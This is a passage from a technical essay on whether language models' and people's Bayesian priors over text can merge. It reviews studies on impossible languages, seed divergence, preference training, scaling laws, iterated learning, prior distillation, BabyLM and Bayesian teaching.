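It would be stronger evidence if a model could learn a language that a person never could. Suppose a source R writes an endless text in such a language, and the model's forecasts of the whole future merge with R's but the person's don't. By the result of Pomatto and colleagues, the model's prior dominates R and the person's doesn't. The person therefore gives probability zero to some event that R gives positive probability. The model must give that event positive probability too, so the two priors are not mutually dominated.

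Many linguists think children are born with biases that prevent them from learning certain languages, such as those whose grammar depends on counting words. Noam Chomsky and others have claimed since 2023 that language models learn such "impossible languages" as easily as real ones. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested this by altering English texts. In some versions they reversed the sentences or shuffled the words. In others they put the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural four words after the verb. They trained GPT-2 small from scratch on each version, five times with different random seeds.

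They compared the models by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. After about 500 training steps, the models differed clearly. Those trained on unaltered English learned more efficiently, and randomly shuffled sentences were the hardest to learn.

Part of this difference comes from the languages and not the learner. The probability of a whole sentence doesn't depend on the order in which its words are predicted, so an ideal predictor would have the same total loss on a sentence and its reversal. The same is true of any shuffle that a fixed rule can undo, but a random shuffle adds uncertainty that no learner could remove. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (Bowers and Mitchell, 2025) similarly argues that the impossible languages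 models find hard are just more complex or random. It also argues that models learn other impossible languages as easily as real ones, and that this disqualifies them as models of human language learning.

In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) repeated the experiment with nine languages and six alterations of each. GPT-2 learned the real language better in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. It usually did worse when each pair of neighbouring words was swapped, but in seven of the nine languages it did at least as well on fully reversed sentences. Real languages differed in difficulty from one another much more than from their own altered versions. Russian and Italian were harder than every altered version of the other languages.

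The results depend a good deal on the set-up. Ziv and colleagues split text into tokens differently from Kallini and colleagues and used a different training schedule, and they acknowledge that such choices could change which language a model learns better. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a final loss of 1.81 for GPT-2 small on reversed text and 0.83 on natural text, but from a single run of each. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) found that, across languages, how well models learned did not separate real languages from impossible ones.

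Size matters too. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, trained larger models on altered English and measured how far each alteration raised perplexity above that of a matching unaltered version:

| Alteration | GPT-2 (0.1 billion weights) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb marker four words late | 32.9% | 13.2% | 1.2% |
| Part of each sentence reversed | 9.9% | 6.9% | 2.9% |
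| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |

The gap shrinks as models get larger for every alteration that a fixed rule can undo. For random shuffles, it grew within the Qwen family, from 33.6% in the smallest model to 39.3% in the largest, which would make sense if better models have learned more about the word order that shuffling destroys. Jia and colleagues think that larger models rely more on meaning and less on grammar.

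The larger models were trained on between 9 and 18 trillion tokens of ordinary text before they were given any altered English. The experiment therefore shows how well a model that has learned English adapts to an altered version of it. Johnston's condition concerns the network before any training, which might have much more difficulty learning the altered English if it were trained on nothing else.

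McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, avoided several of these problems by inventing languages whose lowest possible loss they could calculate. They built each language from several generators that produced short patterns of symbols. In the control languages, the generators' outputs came one after another. In the test languages, the outputs were interleaved so that the last k symbols gave no information about the next one, for values of k from 1 to 8. GPT-2 learned the interleaved languages more slowly, and the delay generally grew with k. For much of the first 5,000 training steps, its loss was far higher on the interleaved languages than on the controls, and anyone who had stopped the experiment then could have concluded that GPT-2 was unable to learn them. But it eventually came within 1% of the lowest possible loss on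 all the languages.

Most of the experiments in this dispute measure how easily a model learns a language. A learner that initially gives a language a very low probability may need a huge amount of text to learn it, but hasn't ruled it out.

The evidence that people rule these languages out is also weaker than the word "impossible" suggests. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply by co-authors of Kallini's study, cites a 2003 experiment in which people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. Ziv and colleagues cite the same experiment as part of the evidence that people process possible and impossible languages in different brain regions. Perhaps the participants solved the artificial language as a puzzle, without the abilities that an infant uses. Researchers can't test this by raising a child on shuffled English. *Large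 Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) notes that linguists still lack a solid theory of what is impossible in human grammar. So the dispute has not produced a language that would serve as R.

### Two networks that differ only in their random seed

Two networks with the same design and training data should come to agree much more easily than a network and a child. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) studied training runs that differed only in the random seed, which sets random elements of training such as the starting weights. They used five runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. At many points during training, they measured the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the runs'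 next-token predictions on a sample of 4,662 tokens.

Agreement between the runs rose and fell during training. For the first 16 steps, they all gave nearly every token the same probability. By step 256 they had learned how common each word is and agreed closely. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they began to use context and moved sharply apart. After that, the larger models slowly came closer again, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had begun. Every model's loss on real text kept falling throughout, even while the runs were moving apart.

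Runs agreed most on common words and on function words such as *the* and *of*. On rare words, they disagreed more at the end of training than before it began.

Fehlauer and colleagues' results suggest how demanding it would be for the learners' priors to dominate each other, though they do not examine that question. A steadily shrinking shortfall in affinity has a finite sum only if it eventually shrinks faster than 1/n. Between step 2,000 and the last checkpoint, at about step 128,000, the amount of text each model had been trained on grew 64-fold. If this period were typical of training continued indefinitely, the shortfall should have shrunk by more than a factor of 64, but the smallest models' disagreement hardly shrank.

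This does not prove that their priors are singular, because the runs might have begun to converge quickly after step 128,000. The models are also very small by current standards, and the larger ones in the study reconverged faster. But these networks shared a design and a body of text and still did not agree within a normal training run, whereas Johnston needs agreement between learners that share neither.

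### Training on people's preferences

Most people use models that have been trained further after pretraining. Developers reward these models for answers that human raters prefer, which changes their distribution over text. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, examined whether this brings models closer to how people behave. They compared 120 pairs of models, each made up of a base model trained only to predict text and a further-trained version from the same provider.

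They tested the models on 10,050 decisions people had made in multi-round games. In some games, the players divided a sum of money or haggled over a price. In another, a buyer had to decide whether to trust a seller who might be lying about quality. The rest were repeated matrix games such as the prisoner's dilemma. For each decision, they gave the model the rules and the history of the game and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the available choices. In each pair, the model whose probabilities correlated better with people's choices won. They excluded pairs in which neither model predicted people well.

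Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons. The format of the questions does not explain this result, since base models still won about five times as often when both models in a pair received the same prompt. But the advantage reversed where players had no history to respond to:

| Decisions | Wins for base models | Wins for preference-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
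| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Price negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Price negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Trusting a seller, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Trusting a seller, later rounds | 31 | 8 |
| Matrix games played only once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Shapira and colleagues suggest that preference training makes models predict behaviour that people approve of. Those predictions are accurate when people behave roughly as a textbook recommends, as they often do in a game played once. After several rounds, people retaliate, bluff and hold grudges, and raters rarely reward answers like that. Preference training is unlikely to have simply damaged the models, since they would then have done worse everywhere.

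A model can win these comparisons without having probabilities close to people's, because dividing all of its probabilities by ten would leave its correlation unchanged. The players also faced language models, although most did not know it, and chose between two or three options, a much narrower task than writing text.

In theory, preference training does not make any text impossible. If the base model gives a text x the probability π₀(x) and raters' preferences give it a reward r(x), the usual training objective is best served by a distribution proportional to

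π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

where β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its starting point. As in the softmax, the exponential is never zero, but the probabilities can change a great deal. Suppose the base model retaliates in 20% of cases, as people do, and retaliation earns a reward lower by 3β than the alternative. The trained model will then retaliate in only 1.2% of cases. Over 100 independent decisions of this kind, the affinity between the two models is about 0.002, so the record of a long game would nearly always reveal which model had played it.

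Shapira and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Robert Kirk and others, which found that this kind of training significantly reduces the variety of what models write. A sample of text from models trained this way will therefore cover less of the range of human writing than a sample of the same size from the base model. This is a practical problem for someone relying on Johnston's proposal, even if no text has probability zero, because a match between the person and the base model would not carry over to the system they use.

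### Does a model's excess loss have a finite total?

The rate at which models improve gives some indirect evidence about their priors. Researchers have found that the loss of a very large network after reading D tokens of human text roughly follows a curve of the form

E + B/Dᵇ

Here E is the loss of a predictor that used the true distribution of the text, and B/Dᵇ is the network's excess loss. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated in 2022 that b is about 0.28 and B about 411, with loss in nats. A 2024 reanalysis of their data put b at about 0.37.

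If a learner's excess loss follows this curve, its total excess over the first D tokens is approximately

B × D¹⁻ᵇ / (1 − b)

The total excess grows without limit for any b below one. With the 2022 estimates, the excess after ten trillion tokens is about 0.09 nats per token, but the total is about 1.3 trillion nats. Ten times as much text would make the total about five times as large.

A prior that contains a grain of truth about the source, with weight w, can have a total excess of at most ln(1/w). If the curve continues forever, the total has no limit, so no positive w is small enough and the network's prior contains no grain of truth about the source of human text. This is an inference from curves that researchers fitted to separate training runs of limited length, and the excess might start to fall faster beyond the data. A network of fixed size should do worse than the curve, because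 its excess would level off above zero.

Two priors can be mutually dominated even when the expected total excess loss is infinite. Suppose Paula and Quentin read a text that repeats *yes* until the first *no* and then repeats *no* forever. At each step until the first *no*, Paula gives *no* a probability of 1/2. Quentin gives the first *no* a probability proportional to 1/n^1.28 of appearing at position n. Both are certain that a *no* will come and consider every position possible, so their priors are mutually dominated. For Quentin, the probability that the text is still repeating *yes* after n words shrinks like 1/n^0.28, and as long as the *yes* continues, Paula's excess loss is close to 0.69 nats per word. The excess loss he expects her to have on word n therefore shrinks like 1/n^0.28, the rate that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated, so its total over all words is infinite.

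In this example, the total is infinite only because Paula stays wrong for an extremely long time on a few texts. On any one text, her excess loss ends with the first *no*. Language models seem to have some excess loss on every large body of text. If that loss shrinks so slowly that its total is infinite on almost every stream, and the model's probabilities stay within some fixed factor of the true ones, the shortfalls in affinity also sum to infinity. The model's prior would then not dominate the source of human text.

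That would remove one guarantee that a person and a model merge on real text, but they might still merge. The sceptic and the optimist merge on the 65% coin, although neither prior covers it, because they make nearly the same errors. A person and a model could do this only if their errors became more alike as they read. The reading-time studies suggest the opposite for current models, whose expectations have moved further from people's as their predictions have improved.

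## Can a model be given a human-like prior?

A person and a model might keep making the same errors if they learned from text in the same way. Johnston's proposal needs something like this, because it needs a network whose starting guesses rule out the same events as an infant's. In 2023 he described three possibilities for how closely the network would have to resemble a brain:

- Any architecture loosely inspired by the brain is close enough, as long as its learning rule gives good results.
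- The architecture and learning rule must roughly approximate the brain's, and the science of 2023 could manage that.
- They must approximate the brain much better than the science of 2023 could.

If any loosely inspired network is close enough, the predictions of models and people should converge as they read the same text, without further work from engineers. If a rough approximation is necessary, the predictions of ordinary networks should keep differing from people's until engineers copy a few important features of human learning. If only a very good approximation is close enough, copying those features should reduce the difference, but some of it should remain however much text they read.

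Johnston rejected the easiest possibility because models in 2023 predicted text better than people but wrote it worse. That doesn't rule it out, since the models' distribution over text might have been converging with the human one, only slowly. The way readers forget repeated passages is a better reason to reject this possibility.

All three possibilities somewhat misleadingly treat the condition on priors as a matter of resemblance. The sceptic and the optimist expect opposite things but have mutually dominated priors, while the two writers who differ by only one percentage point have singular priors. Engineers could therefore make a network much more like a brain without meeting the condition.

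### Estimating a prior from a chain of learners

To copy a person's prior, engineers would first have to find out what it is. People can't report it directly, but psychologists can estimate parts of it by *iterated learning*, which resembles the children's game of whispering a message down a line. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed a chain in which each learner does three things:

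1. The learner sees some data and updates a prior over hypotheses by Bayes' rule.
2. The learner draws one hypothesis at random, according to the updated probabilities.
3. The learner uses that hypothesis to produce new data, which the next learner sees.

They proved that the hypotheses along the chain eventually appear with the frequencies given by the prior, whatever data the first learner saw. Suppose one learner's hypothesis is a random draw from the prior. The data that learner produces then follow the distribution that the prior predicts. Averaged over such data, the next learner's updated probabilities equal the prior, so the next hypothesis is also a draw from the prior. A chain that starts elsewhere moves towards this stable state because the prior affects every step, while the first learner's data enter only once.

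One of their examples has two languages, A and B. Suppose every learner gives A a prior probability of 0.8 and hears a single utterance, which fits the speaker's language 90% of the time and the other language 10%. An utterance that fits A raises the learner's probability for A to 0.97, and one that fits B lowers it to 0.31. If the chain starts with a speaker of B, the chance that a learner adopts A is 37% after one generation, 57% after two, 77% after five and 80% after ten. It then stays at 80%, the prior probability of A.

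The result depends on learners drawing a hypothesis at random. If they always choose the most probable one, each language in this example passes to the next learner 90% of the time, and the chain spends half its time on each. If utterances fit the wrong language 30% of the time, such learners choose A whatever they hear, so the chain stays on A. Someone estimating the prior for A from the chain would therefore get 50% or 100%, depending on the noise, instead of 80%. The proof also assumes that all learners have the same prior and know how the data are generated, that there are finitely many possibilities, and that the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other.

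### GPT-4 on coins, cakes and pharaohs

Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, applied the method to GPT-4 on tasks that Griffiths and co-authors had already given to people. In one chain, they asked GPT-4 how long a random 20-year-old man would live. It answered 65. They drew an age at random between 1 and 65, got 51, and asked about a man of that age. GPT-4 answered 78, so they drew the next age between 1 and 78, and so on. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task and treated the final answers as a sample from GPT-4's prior.

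GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin tosses and estimated the chance of heads. Its answers drifted towards zero and one, as people's do. In the causal task, it judged from samples of DNA how strongly a protein switches a gene on or off, and the pattern of its estimates resembled the human one. The everyday quantities were men's lifespans, the earnings and running times of films, the lengths of poems, the reigns of pharaohs and baking times for cakes. GPT-4's most common answers matched people's in each case, although its answers often varied less. The largest difference was for the pharaohs, whose reigns people overestimate, apparently because they think of modern lifespans. GPT-4's answers were more accurate.

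This agreement is only qualitative. Zhu and Griffiths compared the everyday quantities by eye, because the human results were available only as published graphs. They also tested whether the causal prior they had found predicted GPT-4's answers to new causal questions. For causes that switch a gene on, its predictions correlated with those answers at 0.86, compared with 0.85 for a uniform prior, which treats all causal strengths as equally likely. For causes that switch a gene off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the uniform prior had a slightly smaller typical error.

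The study also concerns the wrong stage of learning for Johnston's purpose. GPT-4 had finished training, and the people were adults who knew about films and cakes. Their "priors" are the beliefs they bring to a new question after a great deal of reading and experience. Johnston's condition concerns an infant and an untrained network, neither of which could answer the study's questions.

Even a perfect match would not show which events get probability zero. Suppose Paula is certain that a coin's chance of heads is a whole percentage, and Quentin spreads his belief smoothly over all chances between zero and one. If both round their answers to whole percentages, their chains can produce identical histograms. But Paula is certain that the share of heads will converge to a whole percentage, and Quentin is certain that it won't, so their priors are singular. Two priors over a short list of answers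 are mutually dominated as long as both give every answer some probability. But merging depends on which events in endless streams get probability zero, and a short list of answers can't describe those streams.

### Distilling a prior into a network

Even if engineers knew the human prior, they would still have to put it into a network. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) developed a three-step method for doing this and tested it on a prior they could write down exactly.

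The method starts with a program that generates artificial languages by combining simple operations, such as joining two pieces or repeating one. One such language contains every string made of an A, then one or more C's, then an F or a B. Languages that need fewer operations are more probable, so the program defines a prior that favours simplicity.

Next, they draw thousands of languages from this prior and generate example strings from each.

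Finally, they train a network to learn such languages quickly, which is called *meta-learning*. They copy the network, train the copy on some strings from one language and test it on others from the same language. They then adjust the original network's starting weights so that a fresh copy would do better on the test, and repeat this with a new language each time. This produces starting weights from which ordinary training works well on languages of this kind.

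They tested the distilled network on 56 languages left out of the meta-learning. It needed about as many examples as an explicit Bayesian program to reach the same score, while a standard network needed about ten times as many. The distilled network took at most two and a half minutes to learn a language, while the program took between one minute and seven days.

On English, the benefit was much smaller. McCoy and Griffiths trained both networks on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to their children. The distilled network reached a perplexity of 19.67 and the standard network 19.75. With half of the text, the figures were 22.7 and 23.4. The distilled network was better at handling repeated structures, as in *the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen*, and assigned a higher probability to a sentence it had just seen. The starting point mattered less with more text, as it would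 if the two networks' forecasts were merging, but similar average scores don't show that they were.

Tarshish and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* that the method does not transfer a prior at all. They argue that a Bayesian prior is a distribution over hypotheses, whereas meta-learning produces one set of starting weights and leaves the goal of training unchanged. Whether the method transfers a prior is partly a matter of definition, because starting weights and a learning rule together determine a prior over streams, so changing the weights changes that prior. But nothing ensures that the new prior is the one McCoy and Griffiths wanted to transfer.

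Their experiments suggest that it isn't. McCoy and Griffiths trained on each language for only 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues continued to 55 passes, the network increasingly memorised its examples and predicted new strings worse. They also examined a language in which some number of *a*'s precedes the same number of *b*'s. The Bayesian program learns the rule from 1,000 strings and can then handle any length. The distilled network got full marks on the original test, which used only the 25 most common strings, but it could not count reliably:

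| Training strings | Most *a*'s in any training string | Most *a*'s for which the network ended the string correctly | Excess loss per symbol (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 | 38 | 0.033 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 42 | 0.023 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 45 | 0.022 |

The Bayesian program's prior gives this language a positive probability, so any prior that dominates the program's must also dominate the language, and its predictions of the language must become ever more accurate. But the network's excess loss hardly fell between 10,000 and 100,000 strings. A finite experiment can't rule out a later improvement, and the network went through a fixed set of strings several times instead of reading an endless stream. Still, the network was close to the Bayesian program on the common strings, but there was no sign that its prior dominated the program's.

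Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) offer another explanation for the network's success in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*. They think meta-learning gives a network useful mechanisms, such as counters, rather than a preference for simplicity. The language *ab*, *abab*, *ababab* is arguably simpler than *ab*, *aabb*, *aaabbb*, but only the second requires counting. They therefore recommend choosing training languages based on the mechanisms those languages require. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* instead uses many datasets to learn a distribution over a network's weights, which is a prior in Well and colleagues' sense. Copying a person's prior this way would require datasets drawn from that prior.

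A network that copied the target prior exactly could never have learned English. None of the invented languages has more than ten symbols, while the parents' speech contains about 17,000 different words, so the target prior gives English probability zero. McCoy and Griffiths's network could learn English only because it had kept possibilities that the target prior excludes. Researchers who want to narrow a network's prior to match people's face the same risk, because any mistake in their account of human learning may exclude something that people can learn. McCoy and Griffiths acknowledge that researchers still disagree about whether children start with detailed knowledge of language or only with general ways of learning.

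### Training on as much text as a child hears

Another approach copies the child's experience. In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, researchers train language models on an amount of text that is realistic for a child. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) describes its two main tracks, which allow fewer than 10 million and fewer than 100 million words. About 40% of the supplied text is speech to children or writing for them. Researchers may train a model on the text for up to ten passes, with no limit on computing power.

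Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report on the third round in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*. That round ranked models separately on language tasks and on how closely they resembled people, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). The winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track learned to fill in hidden words, and the choice of which words to hide changed during training. Filling in blanks can be an efficient way to learn from little text, but it doesn't directly produce the successive forecasts that define a prior over streams. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track in English, Dutch and Chinese for the 2026 round.

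The competition has shown that a model can learn a good deal of grammar from 100 million words. But training on less data doesn't change a model's prior, because the starting weights and the learning rule stay the same. Training only stops earlier, when the model's distribution has had less chance to converge with anyone else's. Competitors change the prior when they alter the architecture or the training method, but they choose these changes to improve test scores. A typical test checks whether a model gives a correct sentence a higher probability than an incorrect one, and two models can agree on every such pair even if their priors are mutually singular.

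Training on a child-sized dataset could help more with Johnston's other requirement, that the person and the model share their data, because text resembling what children hear is closer to a child's experience than most internet text is. But *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites a study of English, French and German in which training on speech to children did not consistently improve models' grammar. Perhaps such speech helps children mainly because they can see what the speaker is talking about.

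### Teaching a model to update like a Bayesian

The merging theorem concerns learners who update by Bayes' rule, which language models don't always do when they answer questions. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this by training models to imitate a Bayesian program. In their task, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated traveller, then finds out which one the traveller chose. After five rounds, it should have some idea of whether the traveller cares about price, duration, stops or departure time.

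The Bayesian program initially assigns equal probability to 624 possible travellers, each with different preferences, and updates these probabilities after every choice. After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested the assistants on 100 new sets of flights. The program's accuracy rose from 58% after one round to 81% after five. Most language models improved little, and the three that Qiu and colleagues chose for further training stayed near the 33% expected from guessing.

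They trained these three models in two ways. Some copies learned from an assistant that always recommended the right flight. Others learned from the Bayesian program's recommendations, including its early mistakes. The mistakes turned out to be useful, as the accuracies after five rounds show:

| Model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian program's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
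| Gemma 2 (9 billion weights) | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The models also did better at recommending hotels and products from an online shop, tasks they had not trained on. This suggests they had learned something general about updating on evidence.

Qiu and colleagues' training made Gemma less human-like in one respect, though they weren't trying to make models more human. Human participants, who advised 48 of the travellers, improved from 39% to 47%. Gemma was ten percentage points below them before the training and 29 points above them afterwards. Training a model to update well is therefore not enough to make its distribution merge with that of a person who updates badly.

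The study also provides little evidence about domination, because with only 624 possibilities, any assistant that gives each of them some probability dominates every other. The trained models approximated the Bayesian program, recommending the same flight about 80% of the time. The results were similar when Qiu and colleagues replaced the program's uniform prior with others, so the method appears to teach a way of updating more than any particular prior.

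### Giving a model a human memory

Oh and Linzen, who found that better models had become worse at predicting human reading, recommend changes to make models predict more like humans. One is to train on less text, as BabyLM does, though they say nobody knows whether this corrects the mismatch between model and human memory. Another is to change training, which ordinarily rewards only the word that actually came next, so that it also gives some credit for words with similar meanings. A model might then spread its probability over several plausible birthplaces for Elvis Presley, as many readers do.

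A simpler change is to flatten a finished model's probabilities. For example, raising each to the power of one half and rescaling turns 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.75 and 0.25. Oh and Linzen cite evidence that flattening improves the match with reading times. But if the adjustment is permanent, a model that has correctly learned that a word appears 90% of the time will keep forecasting 75%. Flattening doesn't reduce any finite text's probability to zero, but it may keep the model's forecasts permanently different from those of a reader who learns the true rate.

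Oh and Linzen also want models to forget. Several studies made a transformer attend more to recent words, or showed it only the last few, and its predictions then matched reading times better. These methods assume that memories simply fade with time, so they suggest trying more realistic kinds of forgetting, in which whole phrases fade together or similar words interfere with one another. They also recommend returning to recurrent networks, an older design that compresses everything read so far into a memory of fixed size.

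Of these methods, forgetting does the most to reduce the difference that seemed most likely to last. In the earlier example of a repeated passage, the reader gave each correct word a probability of 0.5 and the model gave it 0.99, which limited their affinity to at most 0.77 per word. A forgetful model that gives each correct word 0.55 could raise that limit to 0.9987. The affinity over all the repeated words would then fall below one half after about 550 words instead of three. This is a large practical improvement, but a rough approximation of human memory would not be enough, because if the gap of five percentage points never closes, the total shortfall is still infinite and neither prior dominates the other.

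It isn't clear whose memory the model should have. If one reader always gives repeated words a probability of 0.5 and another always gives them 0.6, the two readers' priors are not mutually dominated, and a network can't match both. Forgetting can also make a network's prior too narrow. A reader can turn back the page and predict a repeated passage exactly, but a recurrent network that has lost the passage can't. If the network never learns to make such predictions, its prior rules out something that the reader's prior allows.

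### Mixing in a model of the person

Instead of rebuilding the network, engineers could add an explicit model of the person to it. Let Q be Quentin's prior, N the network's and H a model of Quentin that psychologists have written down. The engineers give H some weight w between zero and one and use the mixture

P = wH + (1 − w)N

This P dominates both H and N, so the network keeps all of its coverage. If H matches Q exactly, P contains a grain of truth about Quentin, and he can be certain that his forecasts and P's will merge. The same holds if H is wrong but dominates Q, because P then dominates Q too. If H doesn't dominate Q, the repair works only if N already covers whatever H leaves out.

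For example, suppose Quentin expects *yes* 51% of the time, independently of earlier words, while H always assigns it a probability of 50% and N always assigns it 45%. If the words follow Quentin's distribution, nearly all the weight in the mixture shifts to H, the better predictor. P's probability of *yes* then settles at 50%, one percentage point below Quentin's. Raising w from 1% to 99% speeds up the shift but doesn't remove the gap.

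The psychologists could account for their uncertainty about the figure by spreading H smoothly over all shares of *yes*. But H would then give every exact share, including 51%, probability zero, so it still wouldn't dominate Q. If Quentin were also unsure and spread his own belief smoothly over the shares, H would dominate Q. The repair is therefore more promising where people are uncertain than where they have fixed habits.

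If engineers got H exactly right, they also wouldn't need the mixture, because they could sample text from H directly. Johnston proposed merging to avoid writing down such a model.

Even an exact H would satisfy only half of the condition. Quentin's prior would also have to dominate P, and therefore N, but adding H does not rid the network of possibilities that he rules out.

On real text, the mixture could also behave quite differently from what Quentin expects. The weight on H depends on how well H predicts, and current models predict real text better than people do. Suppose H and N start with equal weights, and H's loss is 0.1 nats per token higher. After 1,000 tokens, the weight on H will have fallen to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and the mixture will forecast almost exactly as the network would without H. Quentin is certain that the mixture's forecasts will merge with his because he believes the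 text will come from his own prior.

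## Is it easier to agree about a few features of a text?

All these repairs are meant to match a person's expectations about text in full detail. Johnston mainly gets around the difficulty by asking for much less. Someone who wants true text doesn't have to agree with the generator about the choice of words, as long as the two agree about how often text that seems right is true. Johnston calls anything one can compute from a text a feature. The two he uses are whether the text seems right to a particular reader and whether it is true. He assumes that every text in question is unambiguously true or false, so a program given the relevant facts could check it.

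### From texts to features

A distribution over texts fixes a distribution over features. Let f(x) be the features of text x. The probability that the features fall in some set A is the total probability of all the texts whose features fall in A:

P_f(A) = P(all texts x with f(x) in A)

Suppose Paula and Quentin draw from a library of four texts, with these probabilities:

| Text | Seems right? | True? | Paula | Quentin |
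|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide to whales | yes | yes | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Guide to trains | yes | yes | 0.3 | 0 |
| Forged diary | yes | no | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Pamphlet on the flat Earth | no | no | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Quentin gives the guide to trains probability zero, so his distribution over texts does not dominate Paula's. But their distributions over features are identical. Both give a probability of 0.7 to a text that seems right and is true, 0.2 to one that seems right and is false, and 0.1 to one that seems wrong and is false.

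Domination carries over from texts to features. Suppose P dominates Q, and P_f gives a set A probability zero. Then P gives probability zero to the set of texts with features in A, so Q does too, which means Q_f gives A probability zero. Going from texts to features also can't increase the total variation distance, because every event about features is also an event about texts. But agreement about features implies very little about texts. If Paula wrote only in English and Quentin only in Latin, their distributions over texts would be singular, yet the same share of their texts could be true.

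The same reasoning works for an endless stream of texts if we replace each text with its two features, whether it seemed right and whether it was true. A record of these features is far simpler than the texts themselves.

### A prior over four frequencies

Each text has one of four outcomes: it seems right or wrong, and it is true or false. A reader can cover all the possibilities with a uniform Dirichlet prior, which treats every set of four frequencies that add up to one as equally likely. If k of the first n texts had a particular outcome, the reader's probability that the next text will have it is

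(k + 1)/(n + 4)

Before any data, this gives each outcome a probability of one quarter. The prior has to spread probability over the possible frequencies rather than fix them all at one quarter, because learners that fix different frequencies have mutually singular distributions, like the two writers.

If the order of the outcomes is also uninformative under the generator's prior, and that prior is spread smoothly over the four frequencies, the reader's prior dominates it. Johnston requires only that the reader's prior have full support, meaning that it puts some probability near every possible set of frequencies. This condition is slightly too weak, because a prior that gives positive weight to every set of frequencies that are exact fractions, and none to any other set, also has full support but is singular to the uniform prior. The uniform prior also doesn't dominate a generator with fixed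 frequencies, but the reader's forecasts of the next text will still approach those frequencies, as the sceptic's forecasts approached the coin's 65%.

### What a 1% error rate is worth

For Johnston's reader, with error rates of 1%, the four outcomes would be as follows out of 10,000 texts:

| Share of all texts that are true | Seems right, true | Seems right, false | Seems wrong, true | Seems wrong, false | Share true among those that seem right |
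|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,950 | 50 | 50 | 4,950 | 99% |
| 10% | 990 | 90 | 10 | 8,910 | 92% |
| 1% | 99 | 99 | 1 | 9,801 | 50% |

Seeming right multiplies the odds that a text is true by 99, whatever those odds were. Even odds become 99:1. If 10% of a generator's texts are true, the odds rise from 1:9 to 11:1.

The reader doesn't need to know the generator's base rate in advance. Suppose they collect 100 of its texts that seem right, have someone check them, and find that 92 are true. Under the uniform Dirichlet prior, the share of true texts among those that seem right is equally likely to be anything between zero and one, and is independent of how many texts seem right. The reader can therefore update on the checked texts alone. The new estimate is (92 + 1)/(100 + 2), or about 0.91. There is a 95% probability that the share lies between about 0.85 and 0.96, so 100 labels are enough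 to show that the 99% the reader knew from ordinary reading doesn't apply to this generator.

This method ignores everything the reader already knows about text. Johnston suspects there is something between learning feature frequencies from scratch and deriving them entirely from one's sense of text. For two features, a mixture would let the reader benefit from experience where it applies, with little loss of accuracy where it doesn't. The reader could give a weight of one half to the view that the generator matches ordinary writing, where the share of true texts is 99%, and one half to the uniform prior. After ten checked texts, all true, the mixture's estimate is 98%, while the uniform prior alone gives 92%. If the reader instead finds 92 true texts in 100, the weight on the 99% view falls below 0.1%, and the estimate is again 91%.

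### A generator that cannot be true enough

The reader can write down a prior that covers every set of frequencies, but this is harder for the generator, because it has to produce texts with those frequencies. Johnston gives the example of a generator that never learns to write reliably true text. Its prior would give probability zero to very high shares of truth, so the reader's prior would dominate the generator's but not the other way round.

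This matters if the reader learns the frequencies from shared training text and expects the generator to reproduce them. Suppose 99% of the training text is true, but at most 95% of the generator's text is. The reader will expect one false text in a hundred and get at least five. If the reader learns from checked samples of the generator's output instead, the generator's limitations don't make the forecast less accurate, because the samples already reflect them.

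Johnston says his father once asked GPT-3 some economics questions and spent a day looking for the references it gave, which were all made up. Models have improved a lot since then. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that grounding answers in relevant documents has made them more accurate, though not fully reliable. It also reports that the *New York Times* found several invented or misattributed quotations in a book about how AI reshapes reality.

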